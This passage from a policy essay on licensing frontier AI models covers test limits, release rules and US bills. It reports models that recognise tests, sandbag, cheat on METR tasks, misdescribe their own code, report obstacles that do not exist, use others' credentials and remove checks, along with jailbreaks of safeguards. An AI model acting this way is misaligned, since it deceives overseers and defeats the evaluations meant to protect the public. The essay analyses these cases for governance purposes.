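A passed test can prove much less if the model recognizes it as a test. Suppose Heron recognizes 80 of its 100 office jobs as tests and would always behave well in those. Only the other 20 provide evidence about real use, and the testers wouldn't know which 20 those are. With 20 jobs as evidence instead of 100, the highest plausible failure rate in real use rises from 3% to 14%.

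More realistic tests help for a while. But according to Infobae, OpenAI found that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, even when testers build it from real conversations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

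### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might sandbag on a person's instructions or by its own choice, for instance to improve its chances of being deployed.

Apollo and OpenAI tested whether o3 would deliberately underperform by telling it that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. The released model did so in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in the reinforcement learning run. In another version of the test, a score below that level would block deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model's reasoning about the test increased during training only when a high score would block deployment.

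Under a licensing law, a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge could lead the authority to refuse or restrict the license. A model could learn this from public documents, which might give it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The tests are still worth running, but testers should avoid telling the model what depends on its score, and they should look harder for sandbagging on the tests that matter most to the license.

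In a newer case, OpenAI's researchers noticed during ordinary work that when they gave Astra safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes from their follow-up test, which described otherwise matched coding tasks as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

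Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats these tasks as dubious but avoids openly refusing them. For a capability test, though, the reason makes little difference. If Astra also does a third worse on tasks that look dubious for other reasons, its scores on dangerous tasks could be too low.

Comparing scores on matched tasks revealed underperformance that the monitors had missed. An authority could require the same comparison for each dangerous capability, but it would miss a model that underperformed equally on both versions of a task. Testers would then have to find the missing ability by examining the model's internals or training it further.

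### Ambiguous scoring

Testers can also collect good data and still disagree about what it means. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a clear example. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

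Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
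|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The interval in the middle row extends to more than five working years because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

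Each rule is defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so the low figure is a reasonable minimum for research ability. But the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, and for hacking ability, breaking into the test is itself a relevant skill. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would have passed or failed depending on a scoring rule that most legislators would never have heard of. The test plan filed in advance should therefore name the rule, and the authority should also require the results under the alternatives.

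METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The judgment seems reasonable, but it means an outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

Scorers also miss failures. peralice at first thought an automated grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, but on a closer look found that the model had misdescribed its own code. If a grader catches only half of all failures, 100 runs with nothing flagged support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6%, rather than the 3% they would support if it caught every failure. Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting known failures among the logs, but the planted set won't include kinds of misconduct that nobody has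 thought of.

### Improvement after release

A test measures a model with certain tools, instructions and computing power, and users will change all three. UK AISI got different results from GPT-5.5 after lifting the token cap, and from Astra after clarifying the instructions.

UK AISI changed only one thing in each case. Users will have years to combine better tools, better instructions and fine-tuning, and falling prices will let them buy more computing power for each task. The total gain will therefore probably be larger, though no prerelease test can measure it.

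The authority can track part of this change by having testers rerun the capability tests on released models, perhaps every quarter, with the best publicly available tools. Incident reports and the developer's monitoring can reveal new uses between tests. Neither method will detect improvements that a criminal group keeps to itself, or anything that people do with downloaded weights on their own machines.

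### What a license can rest on

How much a passed test proves depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass it. One argument is that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so they provide too little evidence to justify a license. This argument is strongest for tests of behavior.

Suppose that one in ten models like Heron would abuse its access in real work, and that a well-behaved model passes the behavior tests 95% of the time. If a badly behaved model passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that Heron is one of them from 10% to

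(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.4%

If badly behaved models recognize most tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is badly behaved only to 9.5%, so the authority learns almost nothing from it.

METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional prerelease evaluation can't check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. On this view, a clean result from a very capable model is hard to interpret.

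Supporters of testing conclude instead that imperfect tests still catch serious cases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own behavior tests, even though its models were already good at recognizing tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents, AI systems with large computing budgets that search for failures, have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. A license that stopped only such cases would still be useful. Supporters would add three measures to make up for what the tests miss.

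The authority can require a margin between a model's result and the danger threshold, measured from the top of the uncertainty interval. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. If the threshold were 40 hours and time horizons doubled every 4.2 months, successors would reach the threshold in about 16 months starting from the central estimate, but in less than 12 starting from the top of the interval. A license that covered minor updates for six months would therefore have a reasonable margin. GPT-5.6 Sol's results would leave no margin below the same threshold.

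Rare failures show up quickly in real use. If Heron does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, 3,000 test runs have only a 26% chance of revealing it. A limited release would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case within 30,000 tasks, though the monitors would still have to recognize it. A few hundred customers could generate that many tasks in days.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous outside assessment, which would also show whether old fixes still work. Outsiders can evaluate a developer's own tests too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task intended).

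The critics are right about a license that treats a passed test as proof of safety and lasts indefinitely, but their argument is much weaker against one that expires, covers only uses similar to those tested, and depends on continued monitoring. Under those conditions, capability tests can support a decision to release a model, because testers can push it well beyond what an attacker is likely to try and leave a safety margin for anything they miss. A passed behavior test deserves less weight, and the more easily the model recognizes tests, the more the license should depend on monitoring and on limits to what the model can access. Monitoring can't help much once the weights are public, or when a single failure could kill thousands of people. In those cases the licensing authority can rely only on the tests and the safety margin, so it must require a wide margin.

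## How test results decide whether a model is released

Suppose the outside testers report that Heron, with its safeguards off, took over the replica hospital network in 3 of 10 runs. The testers needed nine days to get past the safeguards. In 100 office jobs, Heron never exceeded its authority. Whether Marlow may release the model now depends on the release rule, the part of a licensing law that turns test results into a decision.

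### The parts of a release rule

A complete rule has seven parts. For Heron, they might look like this:

- The director of the licensing authority decides, after hearing from a panel of technical experts.
- Marlow bears the burden of proof, so the director refuses if the evidence is inconclusive.
- The standard of acceptable risk is that Heron must not make a deadly attack on a hospital much easier than it already is.
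- The director has 30 days to decide.
- If the 30 days pass without a decision, Heron stays off the market and the case goes to the director's superior.
- The director can attach conditions, such as selling Heron only to vetted customers.
- Marlow can appeal to a court, and the director can withdraw the license if new evidence calls for it.

Changing any one of these can reverse the outcome. If the government had to prove that Heron was too dangerous, Marlow could point to the nine days and might well win.

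Conditions matter because many test results, including Heron's, justify neither unconditional approval nor outright refusal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes "release gate regulation", in which regulators use independent tests to decide whether to authorize a model. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. For Heron, the director might also forbid Marlow from publishing the weights, require it to monitor hacking requests, and make the license expire after six months.

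Orders to withdraw a model need the same flexibility. Marlow can switch off an online service in minutes, but by then a hospital may be using Heron to manage its patient records. An order that disables the hacking functions, or closes certain accounts, would do less damage than one that shuts down the whole service. Emergency orders under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act can be limited to particular people, uses or channels of access.

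### Burden of proof and acceptable risk

When test results are inconclusive, the release decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell on both sides of a hypothetical 40-hour limit, depending on how METR scored cheating. Under such a limit, the developer would have to withhold the model until someone had a better measurement if it bore the burden, but could sell the model if the government did.

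Under Belfield's release gate, the developer bears the burden of proof. OpenAI took a similar approach to its own work in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study its models' behavior and check its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act places the burden of proof on the government, so if a developer contests an emergency order at a hearing, the Secretary of Commerce must show that "adequate evidence supports the order".

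There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. Marlow knows more about Heron than anyone else, can produce more evidence, and profits from the release. The main objection is that nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, so an authority could always ask for one more test. Officials have a motive to keep asking, because the public will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice a useful product that arrived late. One compromise is to have Marlow prove a fixed list of claims. If it succeeds, the authority would have to identify a specific remaining danger to refuse a license.

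The law also has to define how much risk is acceptable, and the bills do this in different ways. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that the Republican Mitt Romney introduced with four colleagues, the standard is whether a developer has "sufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Officials would measure these risks against what a person could do without any frontier model.

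If officials compared each model with the best one already on sale, every new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. After ten such steps, the public would face a much larger risk that nobody had approved. A fixed baseline without frontier models prevents this, but it may lead officials to refuse a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already download. The authority could keep that baseline and treat the availability of similar models as a reason for a conditional license.

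The FRONTIER Act would instead have independent verification organizations (IVOs) weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were considerably dangerous. The people at risk, such as patients in a hospital that has never bought Heron, may get few of the benefits.

### A fixed score, expert judgment or a safety case

A fixed score is the simplest way to apply a standard. The law might bar any model that takes over the replica network in more than one run out of ten. Marlow would know in advance what result it needed, and officials could not favor a company. But a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test without making it safe, and a good test may stay useful for only months. A score also can't reflect the safeguards around a model unless somebody has decided how much each should count.

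Expert judgment can handle conflicting evidence, such as GPT-6 Astra's good behavior in OpenAI's tests and bad behavior in UK AISI's. But two panels may reach opposite conclusions from the same report, and a company whose model is rejected will find it hard to tell what it should have done differently. Romney's bill combines scoring with judgment. Officials would assess developers' test results with standardized rubrics, and an under secretary would then decide whether the safeguards were sufficient.

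The third method is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer writes the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and nuclear operators need them to build and run power plants.

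Marlow's main claim might be that Heron, sold as a monitored online service, does not substantially raise the chance of a deadly attack on a hospital. It would support this with narrower claims:

| Claim | Marlow's evidence | What a reviewer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals can't use Heron's full hacking ability for long | Testers needed nine days to get past the safeguards, and monitors flagged their accounts on day 2 | A jailbreak that takes nine days to find takes seconds to copy |
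| Thieves can't steal the weights | An outside security inspection | The inspectors did not test for a dishonest employee |
| Heron doesn't attack anyone unasked | 100 office jobs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be 3%, or higher if Heron recognized the tests |

Laid out this way, the argument shows which test result supports which claim, and what Marlow has merely assumed. It also shows how doubts accumulate. If the director is 90% confident in each of the three claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is only

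0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

The argument applies only to the stated use, so Marlow would need a new one before it published the weights.

People can also end up writing a safety case to defend a decision that everyone has already made. In September 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Marlow's staff, with a launch date approaching, could easily make the same kind of assumption about Heron.

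The structured safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September 2026 resembles a safety case, although developers would need it during training rather than at release. Belfield had similarly suggested in 2024 that a developer might have to submit a structured case that a training run was acceptably safe. But if OpenAI alone decides whether its documentation is good enough, it has the same conflict of interest as any developer that judges its own tests.

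A licensing authority should use all three methods. A fixed score can set the point at which a model no longer qualifies for quick approval. Past that point, Marlow would need a safety case, and experts who did not help write it would look for its weakest claim. The director would then decide and publish the reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

### How often the rule gets it wrong

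Any rule based on imperfect tests will hold back some harmless models and release some dangerous ones. Suppose that, over several years, developers submit 100 models and 5 of them are too dangerous to release. The tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. The authority holds every model that the tests flag:

dangerous models held = 5 × 0.8 = 4

harmless models held = 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

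Out of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, the regulator holds 13.5 on average, including 4 dangerous ones, and allows the release of 1 dangerous model. Testing lowers the chance that a released model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. But 70% of the held models are harmless, so developers who complain about a hold will usually be right.

Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, and how often the authority wrongly holds a model depends heavily on that share. If 1 in 100 models were dangerous instead of 5, the authority would hold 10.7 of every 100 models and be wrong about 93% of those it held. An authority that is wrong that often will probably lose political support before it stops its first dangerous model.

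The authority can make its test stricter or more lenient. For example, a lenient threshold might flag 50% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones, while a strict one might flag 95% and 40%. The table shows the total loss for 100 models, counting the loss from holding back a harmless model as 1 and the loss from releasing a dangerous one as C.

| Rule | Harmless models held | Dangerous models released | Cost if C = 2 | Cost if C = 20 | Cost if C = 100 |
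|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Lenient threshold | 1.9 | 2.5 | **6.9** | 51.9 | 251.9 |
| Middle threshold | 9.5 | 1 | 11.5 | **29.5** | 109.5 |
| Strict threshold | 38 | 0.25 | 38.5 | 43 | **63** |
| Hold everything | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The middle threshold becomes better than the lenient one when C passes about 5, and the strict one becomes best at 38. Above 228, it would be best to hold every model.

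Suppose that holding a harmless model costs its developer and customers $100 million. A cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage then gives C = 20, which supports the middle threshold. An engineered epidemic could cost thousands of times as much as the delay, and the formula would then block every model. This suggests that the authority needs more options than hold and release. It could let Marlow release a version of Heron without knowledge of virology, or pay for a better test. The calculation still supports a much stricter threshold for biological weapons than for most other harms.

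A hold can also lead to a second, slower examination instead of a refusal. Suppose this examination clears 80% of the harmless models on hold and mistakenly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. That leaves 1.9 harmless and 3.6 dangerous models on hold, so most holds are now correct. However, 1.4 dangerous models reach the public instead of 1.

The same numbers show what a burden of proof implies. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, holding it is cheaper on average when

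p > 1 / (1 + C)

With C = 20, the authority should hold any model with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. In the example, a flagged model has a 30% chance. A court applying the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", would require more than 50%, and so would release all 13.5 flagged models. That standard makes sense only if holding a safe model is as bad as releasing a dangerous one. If the government must bear the burden of proof, the law should therefore require it to prove that a serious risk exists, rather than that the model is dangerous. A 30% chance of catastrophe is surely a serious risk.

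### How the bills compare

Several American measures and one European law include a power to block or withdraw a model. Baker Botts reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that doesn't comply.

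| Measure | Who can stop a release | Grounds | If nobody acts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | An under secretary of commerce | Insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risks to national security | Developer may release after submitting test results | Expired in January 2025 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Nobody, on the basis of results | Developer has not taken part in testing or supplied information | Developer that takes part may release | Not enacted |
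| American AI Security Act (2026) | The NSA, through its recommendations | Developer has not carried out the recommendations | Developer may release after the deadline | In two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer may release once it publishes its report | In the House |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Developer may release | Private draft |
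| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Broken rules, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Developer may release | In force |

Under all six, a developer that has met its own duties can eventually release its model if the government does nothing, so none is a license in the strict sense. The American AI Security Act comes closest, because developers would have to wait for a review.

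Romney's bill resembles a licensing requirement, but it doesn't expressly require a developer to wait for the government's review to end before releasing a model. A developer would have to test its model with an evaluation that the government designed, notify the under secretary, and submit the results. The under secretary could then choose to start a review, which would have to end within 90 days. If the under secretary prohibited the model, anyone who knowingly released it could face up to ten years in prison. Regulations could have added a waiting period. Without one, Marlow could have released Heron the day after submitting its results.

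Appeals under Romney's bill would also have been slow. A developer that lost could ask for a second review, which could take another 90 days, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 more. The whole process could take about nine months, and a frontier model may be out of date by then.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would let a developer that had cooperated fully release its model even if the Energy Department's formal report on the risks was alarming. Before the department wrote that report, the developer would have to take part in the testing program and hand over what the department asked for, which could include source code, training data and weights. The bill also has the harshest minimum penalty, at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

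The bill does not set a deadline for the tests or define when a developer has finished taking part. The department might therefore be able to delay a model's release for months by asking for more documents, although it has no power to reject the model. The bill is weak as a licensing system but may work better as an experiment. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days the department would have to use what it had learned to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements.

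The FRONTIER Act would let Marlow publish its test results and release Heron on the same day. The government could step in only with an emergency order:

1. If Marlow is large enough to need an IVO, and the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving Marlow a chance to fix the problem. It takes effect as soon as Marlow receives it.
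3. Marlow has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order can replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew that order after making a new finding.
5. Marlow can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order normally stays in effect in the meantime.

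Violating an order could cost Marlow $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for ten years. But the grounds for an order are narrow. The risk must be present or impending, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital might kill fewer people than that. And if Marlow had published the weights on release day, an order could not recall them.

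The act would also limit what other parts of government could do about catastrophic risk. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Officials acting on that ground could not use improvised measures such as the export-control order of June 2026. States could no longer require developers to get approval before releasing a model if the requirement was about catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill in this form, there would be no federal license for frontier models either.

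Anthropic's draft has similar damage thresholds but has a court decide. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A judge is harder for the White House to pressure than a commerce secretary, which matters to Anthropic because it has been in a public dispute with the administration. But judges have no technical staff and may take weeks to understand the evidence. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and explain afterward, and a court checks whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. Acting first seems better in a real emergency, provided the court hears the case quickly.

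### Deemed approval

Deemed approval, which lets a developer release a model if the authority misses its deadline, protects developers from indefinite delay. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government doesn't complete the required process in time, the developer may release the model, MeriTalk reported.

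Supporters can fairly say that, without a rule allowing release once the review deadline passes, an authority could block a product by ignoring it, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. A deadline also puts pressure on Congress to pay for enough reviewers. But the rule fails when the authority is busiest. Suppose the NSA can finish two reviews a month and six developers submit models in the same week. After 60 days it has reviewed four, and the other two can go on sale unexamined. This gives a developer with something to hide a reason to submit its model when the queue is long.

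The start date of the review period can matter as much as its length. If the period starts when Marlow submits an incomplete application, Marlow can send the important documents in the last week. Romney's bill would start the 90 days only when the under secretary accepted the developer's notice, so a slow official could delay the review by putting off acceptance. The better rule is to publish a checklist, start the period when every item has arrived, and pause it while the developer is late with an answer.

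Under American drug law, what happens when the FDA does not respond depends on how many people would be exposed to the drug. A company may begin testing a drug on people if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but it may not sell the drug to the public until the agency approves it, however long that takes. An AI license could follow the same pattern. If the authority did not respond in time, Marlow could give Heron to a few hundred vetted customers, where mistakes are easier to contain. A full release, and especially publication of the weights, would require explicit approval. If the authority missed its deadline for a full release, a named official would have to explain the delay, and Marlow could ask a court to order a decision.

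### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, while Republicans will still hold the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for laws on frontier model safety but calls their scope and timing uncertain. In one exit poll it cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

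The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties and looks like the most plausible starting point, probably in the version that Trahan is rewriting. Gottheimer's bill would have to overcome the administration's stated position. The president's June 2 executive order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk noted. That position may not be fixed, since *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior officials had considered a licensing system modeled on the FDA before the order.

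Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for federal AI safety standards doesn't specify whether a failed test would block a model's release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and may become its chair. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan for continuous testing by the government and outside groups. She has not settled how to enforce the standards, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

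Other proposals go further than a license. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents.

Companies are also asking for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI wants "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", which could as easily mean mandatory audits as a license. With a divided government, Congress seems more likely to pass reporting and audit requirements and a narrow emergency power than a true licensing requirement, though a serious accident could change that quickly.

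### A gate before release, or liability afterward

The case for a gate, meaning a decision that must come before release, starts with harms that nobody can undo. A court can order Marlow to pay for a damaged network, but it can't bring back the dead or recall published weights. Some harms would also exceed what a developer could pay. Suppose Marlow is worth $20 billion, and Heron has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage:

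expected damage = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

expected cost to Marlow = 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

Society would gain $4 billion from a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk. But Marlow would lose $800 million by installing it, because most of the damage would fall on other people after the company went bankrupt.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules set in advance. Rules work better when injurers can't pay for the full harm or may never be sued. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and when running a system of rules is expensive.

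Both of his arguments for rules apply to frontier AI. Marlow would be unable to pay, and it might also escape a lawsuit because victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which model the criminals had used. Developers understand their models better than officials do, which favors liability for now, but required testing would narrow that gap. Cost matters less than in an industry with thousands of products, because the authority might have only about 30 cases a year.

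The authority's mistakes give opponents of licensing a strong argument. In the worked example, the authority wrongly holds back 9.5 useful models to stop 4 dangerous ones. Officials might also use the power against companies they dislike. A license covers only the harms that somebody thought to test, whereas liability gives Marlow a reason to look for dangers that aren't on any official list. Two liability proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

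Supporters of licensing could answer that clear thresholds, published reasons and quick appeals limit the abuse of power. Opponents could answer that requiring insurance addresses the risk of a developer going bankrupt before it pays for the harm it caused. An insurer would charge more for a dangerous model and inspect it before covering it. That would help with moderate harms, but insurers also have limited money and usually cap what they pay or exclude the worst catastrophes.

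Disclosure works well when readers can protect themselves, for instance when a bank reads about Heron's faults and buys another model. But declining to buy Heron doesn't protect a hospital from attackers who use it. The hospital can repair its network only if it learns of the danger early enough, and under the FRONTIER Act the warning could arrive on release day.

Audits are more useful, but a bad report needs to have consequences. Bullock supports federal reporting and audit rules, but criticized the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act because it didn't make clear what would happen if a developer's safeguards were inadequate. A developer might avoid penalties by hiring an auditor and giving it access, even if it didn't act on the auditor's advice. The July bill mostly doesn't fix this problem. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO how it had responded or planned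 to respond, and the IVO would give its opinion of that response. The bill penalizes failing to report, but it doesn't penalize an inadequate fix unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order.

Even so, Bullock gives a good reason to begin with audits. If AI creates serious national security risks within the next ten years, the federal government may need to intervene forcefully, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. An agency that had spent two years writing audit rules and reading reports would make fewer mistakes with a license than a new one. But a dangerous model might arrive during those two years.

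Congress can combine approaches, as it does for American nuclear plants, which need both an operating license and insurance. The argument for requiring AI models to pass tests before release is strongest when a model has a severe capability and the release would be hard to reverse, as with published weights or help with a pathogen. For most other models, disclosure, audits and lawsuits are probably enough, at a lower cost. A license shouldn't protect Marlow from being sued. In the worked example, one of the five dangerous models still passes, and its developer will keep looking for what the testers missed only if it expects to pay for the damage.

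## Prerelease review in practice in the United States and China

In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of new AI models and kept its terms secret. Separately, it restricted two companies' models. China has required a security assessment and a filing since 2023. Its test rules are public, but they mainly cover prohibited content rather than dangerous abilities.

### The executive order of June 2

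In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to offer to the public. It gave the model to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies through Project Glasswing. The model had reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades, according to a law firm's chronology on Mondaq. Anthropic made this choice itself, and another company with a similar model could have chosen differently.

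The White House planned an executive order on AI in May but called off the signing at the last minute. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes that version as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing. But the leaked draft quoted in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* already rejected any licensing requirement, in the same words as the final order. The leaked text doesn't suggest that President Trump dropped a licensing requirement at the last minute, though an earlier draft may have been stricter.

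Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review that works like this:

- The agencies develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
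- A developer can ask about a model it is still building, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is covered.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If Marlow gave Heron to the government on March 1, a trusted partner such as a rural hospital might get it on March 31 and the public later. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last.

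The review also covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could guide a beginner through growing a virus but was poor at hacking, or a model whose only fault was taking unauthorized actions while carrying out tasks.

The order expressly doesn't authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so Marlow couldn't rely on it if officials kept Heron waiting for 45 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

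### The order that took Fable 5 offline

About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was essentially the more restricted model Mythos 5 with safeguards added. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks.

Reports soon emerged that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to help with cyberattacks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off worldwide. On June 26 the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

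Brad Smith of Microsoft, who called for licensing in 2023 testimony, gave a different account of the government's aim. He said officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and used export controls only when it refused, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. On his account, the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable, but the rule about foreigners was the only tool it had. Smith doesn't speak for the government, but his account would explain why officials issued an order about foreigners after making a request that covered everybody.

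The preview evidently hadn't settled whether Fable was safe enough to release. Under a licensing law, the government would have had to decide that before the launch, when Marlow or Anthropic could still have fixed the safeguards without cutting off customers. The government would still have needed emergency powers, because people may find a serious jailbreak only after release.

The government published no standard for how bad a safeguard failure must be to justify such an order. That is a serious omission, because UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. If any successful jailbreak were enough, officials could take down any model they chose. A usable standard would need to account for how much skill and time the jailbreak takes, what the model can do once jailbroken, and whether the developer can fix the problem quickly.

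Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Such controls usually apply to chips and computing hardware. Nolan reported that legal experts doubted whether the action would have survived a court challenge. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue, alleging that the loss of access had significantly harmed its business.

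Other customers had no warning either. A British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight, and Canada's prime minister called the episode a lesson about relying on too few suppliers. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality, presumably so that it could comply with such an order without shutting everyone out.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

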